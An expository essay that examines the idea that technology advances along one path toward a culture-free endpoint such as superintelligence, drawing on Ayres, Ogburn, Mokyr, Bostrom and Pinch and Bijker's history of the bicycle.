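# Technology, Progress and Culture: The Idea of a Culture-Free Endpoint and Its Critics

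## What the narrative claims, and what it means by culture

The linear-progress narrative is the view that technology advances along one path, that culture mainly delays it, and that its endpoint is free of culture. Culture here means the skills, knowledge, shared meanings, norms and institutions that people acquire from one another rather than from their genes or private experience. Versions of the view have a long history in economics and anthropology, and some people now picture superintelligent AI as the endpoint. The view has many critics among philosophers, anthropologists and historians of technology, who do not all criticize the same thing.

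Much of the view's appeal comes from cases like that of Los Molinas, a village of two hundred families in coastal Peru, which Rogers (2003) retells in *Diffusion of Innovations* from Wellin's 1955 account. The villagers drew water from an irrigation ditch, a spring and a public well, all of which were contaminated every time they were tested. Boiling the water would have cut typhoid and other waterborne disease sharply. A health worker named Nelida spent two years visiting every home, including fifteen to twenty-five visits to each of twenty-one chosen families. Eleven of those families took up boiling. Boiling conflicted with the villagers' belief that foods, drinks and medicines were inherently "hot" or "cold", whatever their actual temperature. Boiled water was hot, and hot water was for the sick, so a healthy person who drank it broke a norm. One housewife also asked whether microbes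 were fish, since they could survive in water that would drown a person.

Told this way, the case has a technique that works and customs that only hinder it. But another housewife, whom Rogers calls Mrs. A, boiled a pot of water every morning *because* of custom. She was ill, and custom held that the ill must avoid cold things and that raw water was very cold. Rogers remarks that she adopted the innovation "for the wrong reason", though her water was presumably as safe as anyone's.

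### Five claims

The narrative is easier to assess in pieces.

1. *Direction*: technology follows one path, which nature and logic fix.
2. *Separation*: one can tell the technical apart from the cultural.
3. *Obstruction*: culture's main effect on technology is delay.
4. *Endpoint*: culture's contribution to technology falls to nothing.
5. *Superintelligence*: a superintelligent system is that endpoint.

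This list is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made for different purposes, and most of them hold only some of it. For example, the economist Robert Heilbroner made one of the boldest arguments for direction in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and that no society reaches nuclear power without first passing through electricity. (He limited this to societies that want to develop a technology of production, and thought his evidence made the idea only plausible.) But he also credited the rise of capitalism with setting industrial technology going. Markets and private property are institutions, so on his account part of culture sped technology up. He accepted direction without claiming that culture generally obstructs technology.

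Separation is part of what the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger called the "standard view" of technology. As *Technology and the Common Good* describes that view, technology is purely the harnessing of nature's powers for human ends. In the evolutionary version, technical advance drives change in institutions, while values and beliefs lag behind. The best-known statements of obstruction come from two Americans, the economist Clarence Ayres, who blamed status, custom and ritual, and the sociologist William Ogburn, who wrote of "cultural lag".

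### Why the endpoint does not follow

Someone who accepts direction, separation and obstruction has not yet accepted the endpoint, although it is easy to take the step without noticing.

The claim that culture obstructs technology is about speed. Technology can advance any distance even if culture slows it the whole way. Some obstructions do end. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The navy physician James Lind got a similar result in 1747, and the British Navy adopted citrus in 1795, 194 years after Lancaster's trial. According to Rogers, this wiped out scurvy in the navy immediately. The example doesn't imply that every such delay ends, or that new techniques will stop meeting new delays.

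The US Navy around 1900 suggests the opposite, if anything. Morison (1950) describes how it received continuous-aim firing, a method that let a gunner keep his sights on the target while the ship rolled. A junior officer, William Sims, sent Washington report after report on its results. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that the method was impossible, citing an experiment it had run on solid ground. Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who put him in charge of target practice, and Morison says accuracy rose about 3,000 per cent in six years. The navy had resisted the method even though it had spent the previous forty years absorbing the steam turbine, the electric motor and the rifled shell. Morison argues that a navy is a society built around its weapons, and that its members correctly sensed that a new weapon would rearrange their lives. If he is right, each important invention gives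 people a new reason to resist, however much practice they have had at adapting.

The other argument for the endpoint is that culture's share shrinks. Suppose that culture contributes 10 units of whatever makes technology work in each of three periods, while all other sources together contribute 10, then 90, then 990. Culture's share falls from 50 per cent to 10 and then to 1, even though its contribution has not changed. A share can also fall for a while and then level off above zero. Calculating a share also requires that contributions add up, and often they don't. If a technique needs two things at once, as a recipe needs both ingredients and instructions, removing either one leaves nothing, so neither has a share.

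Reaching the endpoint from the first three claims requires more premises. One candidate is that competition eventually eliminates every custom that slows people down. That would remove culture as a brake, but it would not replace whatever culture supplies, so the argument also requires the premise that something else could supply it. A machine that could find out for itself everything people now learn from each other would meet this requirement, which is probably why superintelligence fits so neatly at the end of the story.

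### What falls under "culture"

The word "culture" covers three things that can behave quite differently. The first is transmitted skill and knowledge, such as how to boil water or cast iron. The second is shared meanings, such as the classification of things as hot or cold. The third is norms and institutions, such as the rule that only the sick drink boiled water, or the rank structure that kept a lieutenant's reports in a drawer.

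All of these are present on both sides in the Los Molinas case. Nelida learned germ theory from people who had learned it from others, and she worked for a public health service, which is an institution. In the wide sense of the word, culture was behind both the push for change and the resistance to it. The case looks like a conflict between technique and custom only if "culture" includes the villagers' meanings and norms but leaves out the health worker's training.

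The obstruction and endpoint claims work best with different meanings of "culture". If culture includes everything people transmit, the endpoint is a striking idea, technology with no inheritance at all, but the obstruction claim is very hard to believe because people also transmit science and engineering. If culture means only meanings and norms, the obstruction claim is at least plausible, but the endpoint claim is only that technology might one day do without its rituals and still keep its textbooks. The narrative can seem to have both a plausible premise and a striking conclusion if the reader doesn't notice the meaning changing between them.

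Morison presents early Bessemer steelmaking in America as a clear example of obstruction, but the case also shows how hard it is to separate the parts of a culture in practice. Ten American companies began making steel by the new Bessemer process between 1864 and 1871, and all but one imported English workmen who knew it. Those companies led at first. The exception, Cambria, used Pennsylvania farm boys, who had no craft traditions to defend and adapted easily as the process kept changing. By the end of the 1870s Cambria was well ahead of the others. The English workmen's tradition first helped their employers and later held them back, because it included both the skill and a loyalty to one way of using it.

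### Three ways to be free of culture

"Culture-free" is ambiguous too. Something is culture-free *in origin* if its makers produced it without drawing on knowledge inherited from any culture. It is culture-free *in content* if it is valid or useful whatever culture one starts from. It is culture-free *in operation* if it works without conventions, norms or traditions of its own. A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem that has other, equally good solutions.

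The bridge at Laufenburg, a Rhine town that is half German and half Swiss, can separate the three. Just before Christmas 2003, a last routine check found that the German and Swiss parts of the new bridge differed in height by 54 centimetres, according to chgemeinden.ch's *Laufenburg, eine geteilte Stadt, die zusammengehört*. Germany measures height above sea level from the gauge at Amsterdam and Switzerland from the one at Marseille. A single spot near Laufenburg is therefore 300.48 metres up in the German system and 300.79 in the Swiss, as *D-A-CH-Geoid and European Alps Geoid*, from Germany's federal mapping agency (BKG), explains. Under the older German system, the difference at Laufenburg was 27 centimetres, so if the German plans put the deck at height *H*, the Swiss plans should put the same level at *H* + 27 cm. Using *H* − 27 cm instead would leave the two halves 54 centimetres apart.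 According to the usual account, the planners knew about the offset but corrected for it in the wrong direction.

The statics of such a bridge are culture-free in content. If the span of a simple beam doubles and the load per metre stays the same, the beam sags sixteen times as much on either bank of the Rhine. But the calculation is not culture-free in operation, because builders need an agreed zero, agreed units and an agreed sign for the correction to build from it. Nor was it culture-free in origin, since the engineers learned their mechanics from teachers and books.

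A single European standard for the zero level would remove the mismatch, but it would still be a convention. The unified European height system that surveyors have developed takes Amsterdam as its reference, and BKG states that heights "are never absolute". Austria and Switzerland have kept their customary definitions for everyday users. One could call the zero level a trivial sort of culture, and conventions of this kind do translate into one another without loss once people know which is in use. Depending on a convention does not make a result defective, but it is a reason to deny that the activity runs without culture.

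The most persuasive form of the direction claim is about content: nature determines what holds up a bridge, and any culture that studies the matter long enough will find the same thing. The philosopher Charles Taylor uses the word "acultural" in a related way, for accounts of modernity as a change that any culture could undergo. Even if the claim about content is true, it does not follow that technology is culture-free in its origin or operation. The finders' culture may have contributed to a result that any culture could have reached, since people might need some culture to reach it at all.

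### Neighbouring ideas

Several other beliefs about technology tend to travel with the narrative, and objections to one often get filed as objections to another.

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society, and in strong forms that it is the main cause of social change. Many definitions add that technology develops by an inner logic, which brings in the direction claim. Heilbroner asked separately whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology imposes a given social order, and on the second question he settled for a "soft determinism". Someone could believe that invention follows a single path without believing that it has large social effects, and vice versa. Determinism also doesn't include the claim that culture drops out. It remains common in public talk about AI, although most scholars of technology favour some form of social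 shaping. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) cites an October 2025 video lecture in which US Senator Bernie Sanders treated AI as a force acting on society from outside.

A related but distinct claim from separation is that tools are value-neutral. EBSCO's *Technological determinism* gives the standard example of fire, which warms people and burns down cities, and notes that others deny that tools are neutral. Heilbroner pointed out that hand-mill workers could practise their craft at home at varying hours, whereas the steam-mill needed operatives at the factory on a strict timetable. An engineer can describe a steam-mill completely in terms of pressure and iron, as separation requires, but the mill will still favour one way of living over another.

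The belief that technology improves life is also a separate claim, because a technological path can lead somewhere bad. Leaded petrol, for example, solved engine knock in 1921, and a century passed before the last country banned it for cars. The Consilience Project uses "the progress narrative" for the idea that innovation, markets and research bring a general improvement in human life. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) reads him as treating technology as an engine of moral progress. The same paper also covers the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, which expects technology to be capable of both great progress and existential destruction.

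Inevitability is perhaps the easiest of these to confuse with the direction claim. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) examines several authors who argue, for quite different reasons, that advanced AI is coming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman pointed to demand, production costs and the incentives of chief executives, among other things. Those incentives come from institutions, so if AI is coming because of firms and markets, culture is a large part of the reason.

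### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) traces the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, through a 1993 talk in which the writer Vernor Vinge predicted a "singularity", to Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

The definition concerns only performance, not where the system's abilities came from or whether it uses conventions. A machine could therefore satisfy it even if it had learned nearly everything from human writing and coordinated with other machines through customs of their own. Calling such a machine culture-free requires a further argument, and a different one for each sense of the term.

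In their statements, AI executives present progress as a line more readily than they present its end as culture-free. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds "a linear progress path culminating in AI" in one executive's essay. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) reads OpenAI's Sam Altman as placing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, at the end of a sequence running from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages. It reads Anthropic's Dario Amodei as presenting liberal democracy and the rule of law as the logical endpoint of moral intuitions that everybody shares. If that reading is fair, Amodei's endpoint contains plenty of culture, and it is culture-free at most in the sense that he takes its content to be valid for everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) departs further from the narrative. Its worst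 case is that AI systems produce culture mainly for one another, at a speed and in forms that people can no longer follow.

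## Technology as the driver of progress and culture as the brake

Clarence Ayres developed the fullest theory of the obstruction claim in *The Theory of Economic Progress* (1944). He taught at the University of Texas and belonged to the institutionalists, a school of economists united mainly by dissatisfaction with orthodox price theory. Ayres's *Foreword* (1962), written for a reissue of the book, describes two forces in all human behaviour: technology, which is dynamic and cumulative, and what he called ceremonialism, which holds change back.

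### How tools multiply

Ayres thought that every invention combines tools or materials that already exist, so the more of them a society has, the more inventions its members are likely to make. He did not think technology advances because people get cleverer, since he believed people a hundred thousand years ago were as bright as people today. He gives no figures, but counting pairs shows how strong the effect could be. A stock of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 tools and 190 for 20. If one pair in 45 made a useful invention, the smaller stock would yield one invention and the larger about four. Each invention then joins the stock, and the number of pairs rises again.

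If inventions come from combining existing tools, that would also help to explain why separate inventors so often hit on the same thing at about the same time. But pairs of tools are only opportunities. Somebody has to try them, nobody can learn every tool, and the share of useful pairs may fall once people have found the obvious ones. Ayres insisted that tools and skills are inseparable, and that a skilled community can rebuild its equipment, while equipment without know-how is useless. He also counted written language, books and mathematical symbols as tools. The dynamic force in his theory therefore consists largely of things that people learn from one another, which are part of culture in the wide sense, so his theory has culture driving progress as well as slowing it.

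### Ceremonialism

The cultural brake on progress has five parts, which support each other. Every society has ranks, and conventions, called mores, set out how people of each rank should behave. An ideology explains why people of high rank have special powers and what awful things will happen if anyone breaks the mores. Adults condition children emotionally from infancy to accept all of this, and people act it out in solemn, frightening rites. Ayres called the whole system "past-binding" because each part gets its authority from being old. Unlike a tool, which can be improved by changing it, a commandment loses most of its authority if it has recently been revised.

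On this account, people resist new techniques out of attachment. The *Foreword* gives the example of ancestor worshippers, who are fond of how things have always been done and hate whatever would disturb that. Their resistance does not come from weighing up a change and deciding against it.

Writing when theories of modernization were in fashion, Ayres turned this into a rough law that the technological revolution spreads in inverse proportion to institutional resistance. He thought it explained why the United States, Canada and Australia, where European settlers had brought their tools and met little effective resistance, were among the most advanced industrial countries. He thought it also explained the Soviet Union's rapid rise, since revolutionaries set out to destroy the old culture first. The Soviet economy slowed badly over the next two decades, so removing old ceremonies is evidently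 not enough to keep technology advancing. Ayres partly anticipated this, noting that revolutionaries can have traditions of their own and that collective farming might be one that held them back.

Ayres also called institutional circumstances a cause "of equal importance" with technology in the rise of Europe, but he mostly meant that the old institutions had weakened. After the fall of Rome, western Europeans kept the old tools while the old authorities lost power, which left people freer to use windmills, clocks, Arabic numerals and Chinese printing. Literacy fits this explanation less well, because Ayres argued that mass education made industry possible in Japan after the Meiji revolution and in Russia after the Bolshevik one, and a national school system is a strong institution.

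Ayres credited the contrast between the two forces to Thorstein Veblen, an economist of the previous generation. According to Gregory (1977), in *The social thought of Clarence Edwin Ayres*, he called it Veblen's "master principle" and saw it in Veblen's distinction between making things and making money, although Veblen never used the word "dichotomy" for it. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson denies that the dichotomy is in Veblen at all and regards it as Ayres's own synthesis of Veblen and the philosopher John Dewey, as Powell reports in *The Instrumentality of Ceremonial Habits of Thought*. Veblen's definition of institutions, which Powell quotes in *Progressive Path-Dependency?* as "settled habits of thought common to the generality of men", fits Hodgson's reading because it would cover widely shared technical habits as well as religious ones. Even the line of Veblen's that Ayres liked best,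 about "the triumph of imbecile institutions over life and culture", describes culture as a victim of institutions.

### Lag and energy

William Ogburn's 1922 theory of cultural lag resembles this idea but differs from it. Ogburn distinguished material culture, such as machines, from "adaptive" culture, the laws and customs through which people live with it. He argued that in modern times material culture often changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay.

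Ogburn's most detailed example concerns injured workers. Under the common law, an injured person had to show that somebody was at fault. This worked tolerably well for accidents such as a goring by a neighbour's loose bull, but less well once there were railways and factories. Ogburn counted 3.5 million American men in industry, transport and trade in 1870. Applying a later death rate of one per thousand, he estimated that 3,500 of them died in accidents at work that year. He judged that sometime between 1850 and 1870 the country came to need compensation laws, which pay the injured without a lawsuit. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, though most of the industrial states had one by the end of 1915. He put the lag between the need and the laws at about half a century.

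In this example, the railways spread without being slowed by custom, and the workers bore the cost. The law also seems to have adapted to industry quite early, in the employers' favour. Ogburn himself records that English and American courts began developing new defences for employers in 1837 and 1841, including a rule that an employer owed nothing if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. Germany adopted compensation in the 1880s, which suggests that politics greatly affected the length of the delay. The theory also does not predict an end to lags. A biographical profile, *William Fielding Ogburn*, explains that with continual technical change one should expect new lags as old ones disappear.

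The anthropologist Leslie White proposed a way to measure how technology drives culture. According to his 1949 law, quoted in *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979), culture evolves, other factors being constant, as people harness more energy per head each year or as their tools use that energy more efficiently. Writers often shorten this to *C* = *E* × *T*, where *E* is the energy and *T* is the efficiency. In *Modern Capitalist Culture*, White uses this law to explain why culture advanced so little for hundreds of thousands of years, when people had only the power of their own muscles.

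In this theory, culture is more a result than a brake. But the formula does not explain what determines *E*. *Culture and Energy Usage*, which credits White with the first full energy theory in the social sciences, raises the question of whether a society can control how much energy it uses. If it can, its laws and customs help determine *E*, so culture and energy use affect each other.

### Who resists new techniques

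The best historical evidence for obstruction comes from the economic historian Joel Mokyr. His *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996) describes how European craft guilds, which ran urban trades for centuries, came to stifle invention through rules on prices, procedures and participation. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling his rivals. He could still have profited by making the same product more cheaply, but the guilds also prescribed how members made it. Long apprenticeships and limits on entry kept out people with other ideas. As late as 1772 a printers' guild used the law to stop a member from building an improved press. In 1855 Vienna's cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way of making furniture from bent wood, arguing that he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The suit failed only when his workshop became an "Imperial privileged factory".

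Institutions did obstruct new techniques, but Mokyr argues that people usually resist a technique because they stand to lose by it, not because they are attached to old ways. A middle-aged craftsman cannot easily learn a new trade, so a machine that replaces his skill may cut his earnings for the rest of his life, whereas a factory owner can buy the machine. Lancashire's mill owners put up little resistance to the steam engine and invested in it, even though it threatened the value of their riverside sites. If attachment were the main cause of resistance, they should have fought steam about as hard as craftsmen fought the factories.

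Losers also need some way to block a technique. Mokyr treats a society's decision to adopt one as a mixture of a market rule *G*<sub>M</sub>, a decision by some authorized body *G*<sub>D</sub>, and a popular vote *G*<sub>V</sub>:

*G* = α*G*<sub>M</sub> + β*G*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − α − β)*G*<sub>V</sub>

The weights can stand for the share of cases that each rule decides. Suppose a profitable new loom gives 100 people £10 each and costs 150 people £4 each. The gains exceed the losses by £400, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The market adopts the loom, but voters reject it by 150 to 100. Direct compensation is rare, partly because it is hard to identify the losers and measure what they lost. The losers therefore have a reason to reduce α and so take the decision away from the market.

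Beliefs do matter in some of Mokyr's cases. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, Mokyr (1997) reports that quinine's association with the Jesuits delayed its full acceptance in Britain by half a century. Oliver Cromwell refused it as a "Jesuit treatment" and died of a malarial fever. Mokyr also argues that schools which teach reverence for tradition can build a bias against novelty into a culture, so that defenders of the status quo need not fight each invention separately. This is close to Ayres's emotional conditioning. Overall, though, Mokyr's evidence is much stronger for obstruction by interests than by sentiment. This difference matters in practice because education might win over people who resist out of attachment, but people who stand to lose their living will probably want compensation.

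### A culture that favoured invention

In 1996 Mokyr thought one could explain why some societies adopt new techniques more readily than others without assuming that their members want different things. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he made beliefs a central part of his explanation. He argued that between about 1500 and 1700 Europe's scholars formed a community, the Republic of Letters, whose members won reputations by publishing their findings and criticizing one another's. Many of them came to share Francis Bacon's conviction that the study of nature should improve material life. Europe's political division helped, because a writer who offended one ruler could move to the territory of another. Mokyr thinks these beliefs and norms helped make invention continuous rather than occasional.

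If he is right, a society can be slow to invent because an institution holds it back or because it lacks one it needs. His 1996 paper cites the historian Morris D. Morris on traditional India, where a social barrier separated theorists from craftsmen and no organization existed to spread knowledge. The barrier is a brake in Ayres's sense, but abolishing customs would not have supplied the missing organization. The guilds, whatever they later became, had also spread technical information and trained apprentices.

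The case for a culture of invention is harder to prove than the case against the guilds. Historians can compare many guilds, but there was only one first industrial revolution, and some explain it mainly by cheap coal and high wages. Ayres could also have replied that the Republic of Letters belonged to technology, since he counted science as technology's intellectual side. But the Republic's members had a hierarchy, rules of proper conduct and a creed, which would normally count as three of his five signs of ceremonialism.

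### The dispute among Ayres's successors

Ayres's own school argued, mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, over how to distinguish technology from institutions and what the distinction was for. His successor J. Fagg Foster had already replaced this distinction with one between "instrumental" behaviour, which solves problems, and ceremonial behaviour, because institutions can be dynamic as well as static. Marc Tool then turned Foster's distinction into a standard for policy, under which progress means more instrumental behaviour and less ceremonial behaviour.

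Powell sets out objections from Wendell Gordon and Anne Mayhew. Gordon granted that norms of behaviour are always more or less out of date, but said that people need them because the alternative is chaos. Mayhew found a fallacy of composition in the argument. People everywhere judge whether a tool or method works, she argued, but it doesn't follow that there is one measure of progress for whole societies. She also warned that economists who see other people's customs as leftovers from the past may stop noticing how much their own customs bind them. Tool answered that his standard applied to every culture but allowed for change, since what solves a problem now may not solve it later.

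Powell, who sides with Gordon and Mayhew, argues that ceremony often serves a practical purpose. He takes one example from Paul Dale Bush, who sided with Ayres. Among the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific, ceremonial beliefs gave canoe-building its legitimacy and so kept the practice going. Ayres had conceded in 1944 that people need superstition for the time being, but he compared this to a lame person's need for crutches, which does not show that nobody can walk without them. Powell replies that the need is permanent because scientific explanations are too complex for people to make sense of all their experience with them, so people also need myth. He gives little evidence for this stronger claim, and since it rests on the limits of human minds, it would not automatically apply to other kinds of minds.

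His other paper makes a more general point. Every new technology is "ceremonially encapsulated" to some degree, because the people who invent it and take it up already live in a society with habits and beliefs. Powell quotes Mayhew's remark that there is no way to "wipe the slate clean", which is roughly what Ayres thought revolutionaries could do. If this is correct, it is a serious problem for the endpoint claim. It does much less damage to the obstruction claim. Bush wrote of an "index of ceremonial dominance", and Powell keeps the idea, so even he accepts that ceremony can weigh more heavily on one technique than on another. Every car has some friction, and an engineer can still try to reduce it. (Friction is also what lets the tyres grip the road, which is more or less Gordon's point.)

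### Recognizing ceremony without a theory of progress

Researchers can identify the ceremonial part of culture by its form, by looking for ranks, mores, creeds, conditioning and rites. They can recognize a coronation, for example, without any view of progress. Whether such things slow technology is then a question for research, and the findings so far vary. Hostility to the Jesuits delayed the use of quinine, while canoe ceremonies helped to preserve canoes. Alternatively, researchers can define the ceremonial as whatever holds technology back. It then obstructs technology by definition, and the claim that it does so gives no information about how much of culture is obstructive.

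The second approach also requires deciding what it means to hold technology back. Mokyr suggests that American aircraft makers after the First World War changed their designs so rapidly that they probably delayed a cheap standard plane, and that some more resistance to change might have helped. He also notes that many opponents of a new technique want a different new technique. Calling them obstructive assumes that the technique they oppose is the advance. In 1959 the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who according to Gregory had been a student of Ayres's in Texas, similarly complained that the idea of cultural lag disguised judgments about what ought to change as statements about a sequence in time. Ogburn's date for when compensation laws became due is such a judgment, because he could estimate the number of deaths from statistics but had to decide for himself how many should prompt a country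 to act.

Ayres gave his answer in the *Addendum to The Theory of Economic Progress*, published in December 1945. Junker's *Introduction to the 1978 Edition* (1978) explains that the addendum was partly a response to a critical review by the economist Abba Lerner. Ayres denied that he needed a standard from outside technology, arguing that the long tradition of arts, sciences and tools already contains humanity's judgment of what makes life worth while. In the foreword he added that every activity has its own sense of better and worse. He thought it ridiculous to look at the caves of the Old Stone Age and the cathedral of Chartres and conclude that one society had wanted caves and the other cathedrals.

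This works well enough for a single purpose. Someone who wants to avoid typhoid can tell that boiled water is better without a theory of history, and Mokyr can show that a guild blocked a better press without one. It stops working when a technique improves one activity and harms another, as the early railways did by making travel better and work more dangerous. Ayres says that one has to judge the aggregate, but somebody must then decide how much each effect counts, and nothing about running a railway or working safely on one settles that. The claim that culture's *main* effect on technology is delay also requires such weights, because it compares everything culture has delayed with everything it has helped. Chartres would be hard to place in that comparison, because its builders used some of the most advanced masonry of their time, and nobody would have paid for it without the religious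 rites the building was for.

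## Does technology develop along a single line?

In 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, a fellow sociologist at Columbia, published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the periodic law, photography and the telephone. If technology follows one path, people who have reached the same point on it should tend to make the same discovery next, and the list seems to fit that prediction. In a modern case for inevitability, Kelly (2010) quotes Ogburn and Thomas on electric trains, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

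Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list like this proves independent discovery happens but can't show how often. To get a rate, Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for rivals to each. Potter found more than one plausibly independent effort for 105 of them, counting even a written description if the mechanism could have worked. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent of the total, at least two parties succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries, unknown to each other, discovered stainless steel. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, puts the share much higher, citing surveys in which almost all significant new technologies had two or more independent teams behind them at about the same time.

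Estimates for inventions in general are far lower, and they differ. Clancy tentatively estimates an 8 per cent chance that someone reinvents a given invention within ten years. A study of patent disputes suggests the chance is 0.02 per cent a year. If those rates held for a century, people would reinvent 57 per cent of inventions on the first estimate and 2 per cent on the second. Potter suspects that the gap comes partly from looking only at the most important inventions, since important problems attract more people.

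A bigger problem with using these cases to support the direction claim is that inventors such as Bell and Gray shared a culture. They lived in the same country, knew the same telegraph equipment and went to the same patent office. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have built up in the "cultural store" and enough investigators turn to the problem. Ogburn similarly suggested that invention depends on existing culture more than on necessity. So the list is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but poor evidence that people with a different cultural store would have invented it.

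### Separate continents

Societies that had no contact with each other provide a better test. Between the end of the last ice age and 1492, people in the Americas had almost no contact with people elsewhere. In that time, people independently took up farming in the Fertile Crescent, China, Mexico, the Andes and probably several other places. They also independently invented writing in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and copper smelting in western Asia and South America. This is probably the best evidence for the direction claim, because so many parallels would be a remarkable coincidence if techniques were simply products of local belief.

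Societies did not all adopt technologies in the same order, or always keep them. The Maya built cities and carved their history in stone for centuries before they worked metal. The Incas cast bronze and governed an empire of millions without a script, keeping their accounts on knotted cords. Potters in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, yet nobody there seems to have built a cart, perhaps because there was no animal to pull one. People in much of the Middle East had largely given up carts for camels by about AD 600, after using carts for some three thousand years.

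Some technologies require others, and Heilbroner was right that nobody gets to nuclear power without electricity. But such requirements usually determine only part of the order. If each of ten technologies requires the one before it, they can arrive in only one order. If they form two separate chains of five, there are 252 possible orders, and if none requires any other, there are 3,628,800. The strict form of the direction claim treats all technology as one chain. Heilbroner's example establishes only one link, and the Maya and the Incas suggest that writing and bronze belong to different chains.

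### The technological completion conjecture

The most careful modern version of the claim does not specify an order of development. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A possible technology is one consistent with physical law and the available materials. He argues that neglecting a capability only delays it, because either people will reach it by some indirect route or general advances will make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. Elsewhere in the essay he remarks that it may be impossible to say where a traveller will be after an hour and yet easy to say where she will be after five.

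Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues. The second seems a real possibility for anything that requires a long and expensive programme with no useful results along the way. The conjecture is also hard to test because it sets no date, so a supporter can always say that people will get a missing capability later.

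Even if it is true, it determines which capabilities people end up with and very little else. Bostrom allows that history may have forks at which quite different technological systems could develop, and that in a rerun the Industrial Revolution might have been a slow trickle of inventions. The same capability can also come in different forms. Airships and aeroplanes both carry people across the Atlantic, so a world with only airships would still have that capability. Counts of multiple invention similarly depend on how broadly one describes an invention, because a broader description covers more people's work. Potter treats the steam turbine as something that both Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons invented in the 1880s, while noting that their machines were of different types.

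Bostrom's definition of technology also fits poorly with the wider narrative. He counts all instrumentally useful information that people can pass on culturally as technology, including language and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. Technology in this sense is part of culture, as is Ayres's stock of tools, so someone could accept the whole conjecture and still reject both the separation claim and the endpoint claim.

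### How the bicycle got its shape

The conjecture leaves the choice of design open. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker tried to explain how people settle on a design, using the bicycle, whose history looks like plain improvement. In the 1870s a bicycle had a very large front wheel and was known as the Ordinary or penny-farthing. By the end of the century it had two low wheels of similar size. A museum label can easily make this change look like a straight line. For example, the Science Museum Group's *Lawson 'Bicyclette', 1879* describes one early low machine as the "first step in the evolution of the modern safety cycle".

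Pinch and Bijker borrowed a rule from the sociology of science, that one should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. For machines, this means a historian can't explain why a design won by saying that it worked, because people at the time disagreed about what it was supposed to do.

Their method starts by identifying the relevant social groups, each made up of people for whom the machine has the same meaning. The men who rode the Ordinary were "young men of means and nerve" who rode mainly for sport. Women formed another group, although convention allowed them to ride only tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful", and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church on a Sunday.

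Pinch and Bijker then list the problems each group had with the machine and the possible solutions. Some groups cared about speed and others about safety. Not every solution was technical. A woman in a long skirt could hardly ride a high-wheeler, and either a lower bicycle or a change of attitude towards women in trousers would have solved that problem. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" for the way one object can be different things to different groups. For example, the Ordinary's height made it dangerous to some people but was presumably part of the fun for daring young men.

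The last step is closure, when the groups stop arguing and one design becomes standard. John Dunlop, for example, offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes on the case, few people liked it because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. Then it turned out to be fast. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy used air tyres to win all of the National Cyclists' Union's championships for safety bicycles, and sporting riders came to accept them as a way to go faster, which had not been Dunlop's aim. Closure can also come through talk alone, as when manufacturers advertised that their machines were now safe. By 1898 everyone took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker therefore date its invention to the nineteen years from 1879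 to 1898.

*The Social Construction of Technology* gives a strong form of the conclusion, that designers stop changing a thing when the relevant groups accept that it works for them, whether or not it works objectively. The bicycle only partly supports this. On a high-wheeled Ordinary, the pedals turn the front wheel directly, so each turn moves the rider forward by π times the wheel's diameter, or 4.4 metres for a wheel 1.4 metres across. A chain that turns the wheel twice for each turn of the pedals gets the same distance from a wheel half the size. Once chains were good enough, riders no longer had to sit so high to go fast. People who had laughed at the air tyre also saw bicycles fitted with it win races.

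Physics had a lot to do with which machine was faster, but nothing to do with whether speed mattered or what counted as a bicycle. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for the distance ridden in an hour on a recumbent, a low machine whose rider leans back with the pedals in front. The following year the sport's international governing body banned recumbents from its competitions. Racing bicycles have been upright ever since, at least partly because of that decision.

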